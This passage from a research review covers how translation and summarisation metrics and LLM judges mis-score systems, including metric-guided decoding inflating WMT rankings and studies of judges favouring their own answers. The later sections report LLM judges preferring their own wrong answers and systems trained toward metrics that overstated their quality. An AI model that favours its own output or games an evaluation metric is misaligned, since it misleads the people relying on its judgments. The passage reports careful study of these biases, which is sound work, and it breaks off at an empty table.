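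LLM judges showed the same pattern in Chinese-to-English translation. When Prometheus 2, an open judge model, guided the decoding, the score it gave the translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

The fall in chrF does not prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation in unusual words can share few characters with the reference. Pombal and colleagues later compared metrics on pairs of WMT 2024 systems that included a Tower system using COMET decoding. Despite the interference, replacing COMET with another metric did not improve agreement with the human ranking. Soft pairwise accuracy was 0.83 for COMET, 0.82 for CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, and only 0.60 for chrF.

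They therefore looked at single passages. They first compared the larger and smaller versions of Tower, both with greedy decoding. COMET and chrF agreed on which version was better in more than 70% of passages. Then they compared COMET decoding with greedy decoding in the smaller model. The metrics still agreed on about 63% of passages, but in about a third COMET rose and chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Decoding with BLEURT also inflated COMET, though by less.

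Finally, Pombal and colleagues replaced chrF with human scores from WMT 2024's English-to-Chinese ratings. They compared GPT-4 and the Tower system with four systems that had not used COMET. For the same difference in human score, Tower had a larger advantage in COMET score than GPT-4 did. This is better evidence of inflation than the fall in chrF because it uses human judgment as the standard. But it covers only one language pair, and GPT-4 and Tower differ in more than their decoding, so some of the gap could have another cause. The paper also proposes a way to correct such scores.

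### Human raters on metric-guided decoding

Part of the gain from metric-guided decoding can be real. In the 2021 test by Freitag and colleagues, professional translators preferred Bayes risk decoding with BLEURT to beam search, and human raters in two later studies also preferred metric-guided output.

Kovacs and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger translation model and got a less favourable result. They drew 128 samples per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them using single metrics and combinations of metrics. Raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and the same rater judged every version of a passage.

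Selecting translations with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MetricX decoding from Chinese to English and MetricX-QE reranking from English to Malayalam. On English-to-German news, greedy output averaged 1.95 error points and CometKiwi's selections averaged 3.74. On speech, MetricX-QE lowered the average from 3.59 to 2.60. Neither the news nor the speech difference was statistically significant, so the results for particular kinds of text are only suggestive.

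Human raters found the translations selected by MetricX-QE worse overall than greedy output. Changing the evaluation metric did not reveal this, because six other automatic scores, from the MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi families, were higher for the selected translations.

One Chinese sentence shows how this can happen. A buyer calls to ask whether a parcel has been sent, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out this afternoon. The greedy translation was clumsy but correct, and the rater gave it one error point. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both selected a smoother translation in which the seller did not have the item in stock, and the rater gave that one 11 error points. MetricX compares a candidate only with the other candidates, without using the source, so a fluent mistake that occurs in many samples can be selected.

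Combining metrics worked better. The best method ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and kept the candidate with the best average rank. Human raters found its translations significantly better than greedy output overall, and it was the best method in every language pair except English–Hindi.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier systems gained mostly in fluency and style, and that modern language models are already fluent, so they have less to gain and the metric's errors matter more. The calculation with nearly equal candidates gives the same result. This would explain why older studies found a clear benefit and theirs did not, but they tested only one translation model, so this remains a hypothesis.

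### WMT 2024: first everywhere by the metrics

WMT's organisers receive too many systems for people to rate them all, so they first produce an automatic ranking, AutoRank, and send the top-ranked systems to human raters. In 2024, AutoRank averaged the metrics MetricX-23-XL, which uses references, and CometKiwi-XL, which does not. The top-ranked system in each language pair gets a score close to 1.

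Unbabel's Tower-70B, which used COMET for minimum Bayes risk decoding, got a perfect 1.0 in the automatic ranking for all eleven language pairs. By average human score, it came first in one pair, second in three, third in four (once in a tie), fourth in one, fifth of 13 into Spanish and sixth of 12 into Japanese. It was in the winning group of machine systems in eight of the eleven pairs, so it was a strong system, but the metrics overstated its lead.

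In their 2024 findings, Kocmi and colleagues blame using COMET both to decode and to rank. More precisely, AutoRank included CometKiwi, which is related to the metric Tower had used. Pombal and colleagues measured this kind of indirect inflation.

CUNI-GA, a smaller system from Charles University, fell further in the rankings. It used a genetic algorithm to raise its translations' metric scores. It had the fourth-best AutoRank from English to Czech but came twelfth of 15 by human score.

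| English–Czech system, 2024 | AutoRank (1 is best) | Human score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 1.0 | 91.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 91.2 |
| CUNI-GA | 2.3 | 82.1 |
| Command R+ | 2.9 | 86.9 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 4.4 | 84.3 |

CUNI-DocTransformer, a more conventional system from the same university, did much worse by the metrics and slightly better with people.

### WMT 2025: a new ranking and a new favourite

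In *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, the organisers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) warned participants that human evaluation was superior to the automatic ranking and would replace it. A year later, Kocmi and colleagues warned more specifically that the preliminary 2025 ranking might favour systems that use reranking or Bayes risk decoding.

The organisers also rebuilt AutoRank to give equal weight to two LLM judges without references, two trained metrics with references (MetricX-24 and xCOMET) and the reference-free CometKiwi. They hoped that the different kinds of metric would make different mistakes, and that the LLM judges would be less biased towards reranked translations. However, some teams had already used the same judging method as a reward in training.

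For 24% of the translated paragraphs, the most and least favourable of the five metrics were at least six tenths of the ranking apart. Yet their average again favoured one system, placing Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, first in all but one language pair. Human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Its best human result was somewhere between first and third, from English to Korean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 pairs.

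*Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* reports that the system's developers first trained the model to imitate pseudo-references, which were translations produced by several expert systems. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined several measures and aimed at agreement with both human preferences and evaluation metrics. Interference is therefore a likely reason for the drop, though nobody has measured how much it contributed.

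The training probably also produced real improvement. Among systems with open weights and no more than 20 billion parameters, Shy-hunyuan-MT was in the winning group for ten language pairs, more than any other.

Other teams used metrics heavily and still did well with human raters. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system that used Bayes risk decoding and a reference-free metric to choose its outputs, came first outright in English-to-Chinese translation. Wenyiil, which used the same two methods plus automatic correction, came between first and third in English-to-Ukrainian. Eleven teams reported using Bayes risk decoding in 2025, so its use alone poorly predicts how human raters will rank a system.

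Bias in AutoRank can affect the official ranking. In 2025, human raters evaluated about 18 systems per language pair. The organisers first selected the eight best smaller open systems by AutoRank, then filled the remaining places in AutoRank order. Systems that were not selected kept their automatic rank as their official rank. If the metrics underrated a good system badly enough to exclude it, human raters could not correct the mistake.

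### The 2026 contest

WMT kept human evaluation for its 2026 contest. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on software for human evaluation of translations, cites the 2026 findings under the title *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. If a contest relies on machine-written references, they could also introduce interference, because a competitor's model may have helped to write them.

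## Summarisation: better summaries with lower scores

A translator has to convey everything in the source, but a summariser has to choose what to leave out. A metric for summaries therefore needs a standard for what matters in an article. QuestEval's standard comes from the human summaries in CNN/DailyMail, and Deutsch and colleagues used QuestEval to score systems trained on the same dataset.

### QuestEval's question weights

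*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) derived the question weights from existing summaries. A program generated questions from each article, and a question-answering model tried to answer them from the article's human-written summary. If the summary contained an answer, the question was labelled important. The weighting model learned to predict this label, and its predicted probability is the question's weight.

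The weights affect only recall, the part of the score that measures how much of the article a summary covers:

recall = Σ w(q) a(q) / Σ w(q)

Here w(q) is the weight of question q, and a(q) is the estimated probability that the summary answers it. Suppose an article yields three questions with weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. A summary that answers only the first has a recall of 0.60, and one that answers only the other two has a recall of 0.40. With equal weights, the first would have a recall of 0.33 and the second 0.67.

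The other part, precision, uses questions generated from the summary. The question-answering model answers them from the article, and the program counts the words these answers share with the summary's answers. "ACL" gets no credit when the article's answer is "Association for Computational Linguistics", so an accurate summary can lose marks for rewording. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

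Deutsch and colleagues found that nearly all the systems in SummEval and REALSumm had higher QuestEval scores than the human references, as did the summaries they had built to maximise QuestEval. QuestEval weights its questions using a model trained on human summaries, which learns which questions editors usually answer. An individual editor sometimes picks something unusual. A summariser trained on the same data also learns the usual choice, so it may answer more of the heavily weighted questions than the editor did.

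Deutsch and colleagues suspect a cause of this kind, but their experiment does not isolate it because they used the weighted version throughout. On SummEval, Scialom and colleagues found that the weights hardly changed QuestEval's average correlation with human ratings, which was 0.335 with learned weights and 0.331 with equal ones. The effect on human references could be larger, or it could be negligible.

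### Were these references any better?

It is doubtful that the human references in CNN/DailyMail are better than the systems' summaries, although Deutsch and colleagues thought this very likely. *SummEval* (2020), which introduced the collection of the same name, found references that contained click-bait, pointers to other articles and dates without context. Many were also incoherent because they consisted of bullet points joined together. A reference that mentions something not in the article deserves a lower QuestEval score.

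For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), freelance writers wrote new summaries, which crowd workers rated much higher than the original references in CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Even better-written references do not always beat machine summaries. For *References Matter* (2025), three students rated summaries of 48 documents from various genres, with four by language models and five by humans for each document. The models' summaries typically scored higher.

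However, QuestEval's ranking is right only if the references are worse than almost every system's summaries. In SummEval, experts gave BART's summaries an average of 4.57 out of 5 and GPT-2's 3.57, so the references would have to rank near the bottom of a wide range. They may be that bad, but Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings to check this. Their result is therefore weak evidence that QuestEval penalises better summaries.

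### Readers preferred GPT-3

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) allows a stronger test because it had people compare three summarisers directly. BRIO was the best fine-tuned system of the time, with one version trained on CNN/DailyMail and another on XSum, which uses BBC articles. T0 was trained to follow instructions for many tasks, and its training data included both collections. As far as the researchers knew, GPT-3 had not been trained on either. They gave it each article with an instruction to summarise it, in three sentences for CNN articles and one for BBC articles.

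The researchers used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from spring 2022, which GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen in training. Three annotators read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The researchers didn't define quality for them, but asked them to think of what they would want to read while browsing the web. They also helped BRIO by replacing the roughly 30% of its BBC summaries that were useless (one read "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus") with better attempts.

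The table gives the share of articles for which a majority chose each system.

| Choice | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, CNN | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| Worst, CNN | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| Best, BBC | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| Worst, BBC | 56% | 29% | 15% |

GPT-3's lead was statistically significant on both sets of articles, but preferences varied, and the three annotators unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. Its sentences were longer than BRIO's, at 23 words against 16 for CNN and 28 against 20 for the BBC, which may explain some of its votes.

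### What the reference-based metrics got wrong

Goyal and colleagues then ran automatic metrics on the same systems, using 500 older test articles from each of four collections. The readers had judged summaries of different articles.

On CNN, GPT-3 scored about 7 points lower than BRIO (24.7 against 31.4) on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words a summary shares with the reference. On XSum, it scored 20 points lower. Researchers usually take a gap of 5 points to mean that people will prefer the higher-scoring system. BRIO also beat GPT-3 on every other reference-based metric in the study, for both collections.

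These metrics give higher scores to summaries that resemble the references, and BRIO had trained on thousands of those references. T0's results support this explanation. It had a higher ROUGE-L than GPT-3 on the three collections in its training data and a lower one on the fourth, Newsroom, which it had not trained on.

Human scores can have the same problem if they depend on references. In RoSE, another collection, annotators score each summary by how many of the reference's facts it contains. BART's summaries averaged 0.37 and GPT-3's averaged 0.27.

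Deutsch and colleagues advise collecting human references instead of using reference-free metrics. This part of the study is a problem for that advice, because a better system can also score lower when its output is compared with a poor reference. It is not evidence against reference-free metrics.

### What the reference-free metrics got wrong

Seven of the metrics used no reference. SUPERT compares a summary with sentences automatically picked from the article as important, and BLANC tests how much the summary helps a language model with the article's text. The other five estimate factual accuracy. QuestEval and QAFactEval use questions, while FactCC, DAE and SummaC predict whether the summary follows from the article. A higher score is better on all seven.

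| Metric | BRIO, CNN | T0, CNN | GPT-3, CNN | BRIO, XSum | T0, XSum | GPT-3, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERT | 0.559 | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.446 | 0.454 | 0.506 |
| BLANC | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.059 |
| QuestEval | 0.733 | 0.780 | 0.725 | 0.831 | 0.796 | 0.806 |
| QAFactEval | 3.83 | 3.75 | 3.64 | 1.86 | 2.03 | 2.95 |
| FactCC | 0.182 | 0.201 | 0.243 | 0.203 | 0.222 | 0.398 |
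| DAE | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.667 | 0.304 | 0.339 | 0.637 |
| SummaC | −0.053 | −0.061 | −0.073 | −0.329 | −0.304 | −0.263 |

For CNN, readers ranked GPT-3 first, BRIO second and T0 third, and none of the seven metrics gives that order. Four rank GPT-3 last, two rank it second, and only FactCC ranks it first. For XSum, every metric except QuestEval gives the same order that readers gave for the BBC articles. Goyal and colleagues conclude that no metric matches the readers' rankings on both collections. That is correct, but these metrics fail mostly on CNN, whereas the reference-based metrics failed on both.

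The readers' preferences are also an imperfect standard for the five accuracy metrics, because people may prefer a summary that contains a mistake. Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors when they read GPT-3's summaries, so its low accuracy scores on CNN look wrong, but they did not count errors systematically. SUPERT, one of the two metrics meant to measure overall quality, scored GPT-3 just 0.003 below BRIO on CNN.

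### How a new style loses marks

Goyal and colleagues give two reasons why a reference-free metric can still favour systems trained on reference summaries. FactCC and DAE, they write, learned from reference summaries as examples of accurate text, so they give higher scores to summaries with similar features. QuestEval and QAFactEval were not trained this way, but their developers chose the components by testing them on summaries from fine-tuned systems. Components that catch those systems' typical errors may not suit other kinds of summary.

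The summaries of one of the CNN articles, on mortgage rates, show the difference in style. BRIO's summary begins with the rate for a 30-year mortgage, which "averaged 5.09% in the week ending June 2", and stays close to the article's wording. GPT-3's summary says rates have fallen slightly but are "still well above last year's levels", and that buyers are struggling. A metric like QuestEval generates questions about names, figures and nouns. It can easily match "5.09%" with the article, but the article gives a number, 2.99%, for "last year's levels". The two answers mean the same but share no words, so GPT-3's summary could score lower for a correct statement.

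The amount of copying may also explain why the metrics did better on XSum. In GPT-3's summaries of these BBC articles, 42% of the word pairs did not occur in the article, compared with 61% for BRIO and 67% for T0. GPT-3 copied the most and scored highest on most metrics. For CNN, GPT-3 copied less than BRIO (41% new pairs against 36%) and mostly scored lower. T0 fits this explanation less well, because it copied even less than GPT-3 for CNN and still scored higher on four of the five accuracy metrics.

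### Word overlap, length and perplexity

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested this explanation on FactCC and DAE. A metric that rewards copying will favour any system that copies, whether or not the metric and the system share a model or training data.

One study used expert ratings of factual consistency for SummEval's 16 systems and measured copying by *density*, which is based on the length of the passages a summary takes from the article. FactCC correlated with the human ratings at 0.36 and with density at 0.59. For DAE, the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. Copied text is usually accurate, so a metric can do quite well by measuring little besides copying, but it then has trouble judging systems that are accurate in their own words.

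To check this, Durmus and colleagues compared how often each metric ranked a pair of systems correctly, first for all pairs and then only for pairs of systems that copy little but are still accurate (rated above 4.5 out of 5).

| Metric | All pairs | Accurate systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC retrained on a newer model | 78% | 28% |
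| The same, trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Guessing would get 50%, so these metrics did worse than chance among the best systems. For the last row, the researchers added a second component to predict density from the metric's internal representation of a summary, then trained the representation to make that prediction fail. The two versions are otherwise the same, so the rise from 28% to 59% is good evidence that density had caused many of the errors. However, 59% is still poor, and the accurate systems are a small part of an already small collection.

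Their results on length and perplexity come from dialogue, where a metric scores a chatbot's reply. On PersonaChat, a collection of conversations, the metric USL-H correlated about as strongly with reply length (0.51) as with human ratings (0.50). On TopicalChat, simply combining length and perplexity under GPT-2 predicted human ratings better than any of the learned metrics.

Copying and length are alternative explanations to self-preference, but perplexity is harder to separate from it, because a metric that rewards low perplexity, and so predictable text, will tend to favour the outputs of similar models.

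### BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore

Liu and colleagues tested for self-preference more directly by having language models score one another's summaries. Nineteen of their 20 metrics were versions of BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore. These metrics score a summary by its probability given the article or, when a reference is used, given the human summary.

This helps to explain why self-preference was weaker with references but did not disappear. The same model computes the probabilities in both cases, so a reference does not remove the model's biases from the score. It may weaken them because a short human summary narrows down the expected wording more than a whole article does. Many of these metrics also favoured longer summaries, but less strongly with references.

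Liu and colleagues give no single figure for the size of the self-preference, and one would be hard to interpret because they rescale each metric's scores so that its lowest-rated summariser gets 0 and its highest-rated gets 1. If three summarisers have raw scores of −3.0, −1.2 and −1.0, for example, the second gets 0.9 after rescaling. If the worst had scored −1.4 instead, the second would get 0.5, even though the top two had the same raw scores as before. The rescaled scores can therefore show that a metric ranked its own model first, but not how many undeserved points it gave that model.

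They also compared the metrics with expert ratings of SummEval summaries. The correlations of the reference-free versions ranged from −0.11 to 0.55 for consistency and from −0.17 to 0.43 for relevance. With correlations this weak, much of the variation in scores could come from factors other than quality.

Surface features could produce part of the apparent self-preference. No single feature can explain all of it, because T5-based and BART-based metrics rank the same summaries differently. But each family of metrics might give higher scores for a feature common in its own models' summaries, such as length in BART's case. To separate the effect of surface features from true self-preference, one would have to hold length and copying constant and check whether the preference remains.

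### A prompted judge agrees with readers

The GPT-3 study did not show how readers would rate summaries of the older articles on which it ran the metrics. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*, Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) had three annotators rate summaries of 100 of that study's CNN articles from 1 to 5. They compared the ratings with older metrics and with ICE, an LLM judge prompted with four rated examples.

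| Score | GPT-3 | BRIO | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 4.80 | 4.65 | 4.27 |
| ICE | 0.937 | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| BARTScore, no reference | −1.25 | −0.71 | −0.96 |
| ROUGE-L | 22.1 | 28.2 | 26.6 |

BARTScore ranked the best system, GPT-3, last on articles from the same set that people had rated. Self-preference would also predict this, since the CNN version of BRIO is a fine-tuned BART. Length does not explain the low ranking, because GPT-3's summaries tended to be longer and BARTScore usually rewards length.

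ICE gave the same order as the annotators, overall and for each of the four qualities they rated. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it had no training on reference summaries. There is another possible reason. ICE runs on text-davinci-003, the successor of the GPT-3 model that wrote the winning summaries, so self-preference would have pushed its scores in the right direction. It also ranked BRIO above T0, which self-preference cannot explain. (For relevance, ICE used a reference, so it was not entirely reference-free.)

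### Recent judges

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied BARTScore, used much stronger judges in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 wrote summaries and judged one another's. The source texts included Chinese novels, scientific papers, news and EU laws. Crowd workers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. The model judges did so in 70% to 95%, with no model judging its own summaries.

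These judges could therefore recognise when a summary was better than their own, at least when the difference was fairly large. Human summaries were better mainly in content, while crowd workers rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent than the human ones.

When the researchers also let each model judge its own summaries, the human lead shrank for all five models on all four qualities, and three narrow leads became deficits. On coherence, for example, the human lead over GPT-5.4 fell from 0.02 points to −0.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a fifth judge moved the average by 0.15, so the gap in GPT-5.4's own scores must have been about 0.75 points more favourable to itself than the average gap from the other four judges.

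*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* concludes that self-preference shows mainly in coherence and conciseness, because the three reversals occurred there. But the human lead shrank most on faithfulness, by 0.14 points on average compared with 0.08 for coherence. The faithfulness lead over Claude fell from 0.49 to 0.26, which implies that Claude rated its own summaries more than a full point higher than the other judges did. Faithfulness had no reversals only because the human lead was large.

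Not every model overrates its own summaries. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other judges did, while Llama-3.1-70B rated its own less favourably.

Smaller judges gave nearly the opposite result on human summaries. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters on CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, using human summaries of about 100 words and asking models for the same length. The judges rarely chose the human summary, even over one by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Most preferred the machine summary more strongly when the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases.

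Some of those choices may have been right, given the poor quality of the CNN/DailyMail references, but Fang and colleagues collected no human ratings to check them against. The larger judges may have chosen differently because of their ability or because the other study used better human summaries. Nobody has run both groups of judges on the same material.

Surface features still affect LLM judges. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score the SummEval summaries. Agreement with experts was moderate for coherence, consistency and relevance, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.48 and 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For fluency it was negative (−0.42 and −0.11). All SummEval summaries are in lower case, and the instructions told the judges to look for formatting problems, so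 they may have marked down well-written sentences for missing capitals. Crowd workers disagreed with the experts on fluency almost as much.

LLM judges still tend to favour longer summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 recent Guardian science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers forced all summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the slightly longer one won 57%. One judge, GPT-OSS-120b, had also written some of the summaries, but overall it didn't favour them more than the other judges did.

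Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings to establish which summaries were better, but they did check whether each judge gave consistent verdicts. When they swapped the order of two summaries of similar length and did not allow a tie, between 24% and 53% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. A judge this inconsistent will often miss a small improvement, even if it does not favour its own model's summaries.

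## Telling self-preference in LLM judges apart from quality and error

An LLM judge that picks its own answer may be right, because strong models often write the better answer. It may also be guessing. A judge that chooses at random between two answers will pick its own half the time, even when it is the worse one, without favouring itself. To show self-preference, researchers have to find that a judge chooses its own answer more often than quality and ordinary error can explain. The size of that excess depends heavily on how they measure it.

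### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. By recognition they mean that a model can pick out its own text more often than chance, with no claim about self-awareness. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised 1,000 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 from XSum. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a human, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written.

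GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly against human ones. The researchers had no human ratings, but they could compare the judges with each other. If two models agreed about quality and one gave its own summaries a 60% preference, the other should give its own 40%. The two figures added up to more than 100% for every pair of models, so a shared view of quality cannot explain all of the preference.

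However, swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. A version's preference for its own summaries increased almost linearly with its ability to identify them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, showed the same relationship.

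A model's ability to recognise its own summaries may not cause it to prefer them. In both the recognition and preference tasks, the model reads two summaries and answers "1" or "2", so a model trained to give the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which is better. Panickssery and colleagues call their results evidence for the causal claim, not proof. They also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name, but on CNN/DailyMail the swap made no clear difference.

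Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed another explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They found that judges rated predictable, low-perplexity text higher than humans did, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so it would favour that text without recognising it, much as Prism-src does. Neither explanation establishes whether the favoured text is worse.

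### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks whose answers a program can check: maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers then looked at the comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct.

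*Legitimate self-preference* is the share of a judge's votes for its own answer in which that answer was correct. *Harmful self-preference* is the rate at which a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong. Some results for MATH500 follow.

| Judge | Chose itself, all comparisons | Legitimate | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8% | 52% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27% | 81% | 64% |
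| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 94% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 97% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 97% | 86% |

Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to. When their own answer was wrong, they also tended to choose it more often than weaker models did. This pattern was clear on MATH500 and MMLU but less clear on code. Llama-3.3-70B is an exception, since its harmful rate is about the same as the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B's.

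Qwen2.5-72B can score both 97% and 86% because the two rates cover different cases. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's 100 times, exactly one answer is correct each time, and the judge's is correct in 95. If it always chose itself, its legitimate share would be 95%, because 95 of its 100 choices would be right. Its harmful rate would be 100%, because it would also choose itself in all five cases where it was wrong. A high legitimate share therefore mostly shows that the model is good at maths. Chen and colleagues also report that better problem solvers are more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Part of that follows from the design, since if every judge always chose itself, the better problem solvers would still be the more accurate judges.

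A judge's self-preference depends heavily on the opponent. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one from GPT-4o 21% of the time, but over a correct one from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B every time. Authorship alone would not produce this difference. A small model may pick the right option but explain it badly, which makes its answer look wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred itself to GPT-4o, it was right only 45% of the time, so its high share of legitimate self-preference on this test came from comparisons with weaker opponents.

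The 86% on MATH500 is also less reliable than it looks. It is an average over seven opponents, with 100% for five and about 50% for GPT-4o and Mistral Small. A model this good rarely loses to a weak opponent, so each 100% is probably based on only a few questions.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) object that the rate of harmful self-preference includes ordinary mistakes, because a question that a model answered wrongly is probably also hard for it to judge.

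They start from a simple measure of bias, the judge's average probability of voting for itself minus the share of questions on which its answer really is better. Let A be that share. Let H be the average probability it gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and L the same when it is better. Then

bias = (1 − A) × H − A × (1 − L)

The first term measures the credit a judge wrongly gives its own worse answers, and the second measures the credit it fails to give its better ones. For a judge that picks at random, H and L are both 0.5. If its answers are better on 20% of questions, its bias is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it seems to favour itself. If they are better on 80%, its bias is −0.3, and it seems to undervalue its own answers, though it still picks at random. The total is therefore misleading, and Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on H, which is close to what Chen and colleagues call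 harmful self-preference.

To remove ordinary error from H, they take a question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's and find a third model whose answer also lost to the opponent's. The judge then compares the opponent's answer with the third model's. Neither answer is the judge's own, so any vote for the third model's answer is ordinary error. Self-preference is the probability the judge assigned to its own losing answer minus the probability it assigned to the third model's.

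On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%, 20 points more than the 34% it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own 31% and the others 36%, so it did not favour itself. The control also helps to explain the odd MMLU result. Against correct answers from Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 99.6%, but it also gave other models' wrong answers 87%, so most of its apparent self-preference came from rating the small model's answers low.

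The researchers reran experiments from four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen. The table shows their results averaged over the judges in each task. An excess counts as significant if it is positive with p below 0.05.

| Task | Probability given to own worse answer | Excess over the replacement | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 39% | 2 points | 2 of 11 |
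| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 49% | 7 points | 7 of 11 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 33% | 4 points | 7 of 11 |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 33% | −3 points | 1 of 3 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 38% | 7 points | 5 of 8 |
| Translation and truthfulness | 34% | 8 points | 6 of 6 |
| News summaries | 48% | −21 points | 0 of 4 |

In total, 28 of the 54 results remain significant, and 21 are zero or negative.

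### What the 89.6% means

This paper uses its best-known figure, 89.6%, in two different senses. According to the abstract, the results that stay significant cover 89.6% of all measured self-preference, which would mean that most of it survives. The introduction instead attributes 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, so the conclusion leaves only 10.4% above the control.

The detailed results support the introduction and the conclusion. The average percentage reduction is 89.6% over the 50 results outside news summarisation, and 93.5% over all 54. Both averages include reductions above 100%, which occur wherever a judge favoured the replacement. Counting each of those as exactly 100% lowers the first average to 85%. So roughly nine tenths of the support judges gave to their own worse answers would have gone to another model's worse answer too. Individual judges differ widely from that average;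 on AlpacaEval, for example, Gemma-2-9B kept 23 points of its original 44-point excess.

The control is weaker where quality is a matter of degree. Unlike wrong answers to a maths problem, losing summaries can differ greatly in quality. The losing summaries that replaced GPT-4's own came from newer models such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may well have been better. That could explain why GPT-4 gave the replacements on XSum an average probability of 70% and its own summaries only 47%. Another LLM, GPT-5, had also decided which summaries lost. The negative results for summaries therefore don't show that the preference Panickssery and colleagues found was all error.

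A judge may also accept its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake again. A stricter version of the control accounts for this by keeping only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. A judge that only repeated its mistake would accept both equally often. Averaged over the maths, multiple-choice and code tasks, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own version by 8 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Llama-3.3-70B by 13. The other eight judges showed no such preference. This is the best evidence that some strong models favour their own way of putting an answer, although their explanations may also have been more convincing than the replacements'.

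### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that were supposed to be equally good. Twenty models answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

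Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, twice per pair with the order swapped. The researchers counted how often the judge chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they designated one of two other models as the target, had the judge compare equal answers by the two, and counted how often it chose the target's answer both times. Self-preference is the rate at which the judge chose its own answer minus the baseline rate.

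| Judge | Chose itself | Chose the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
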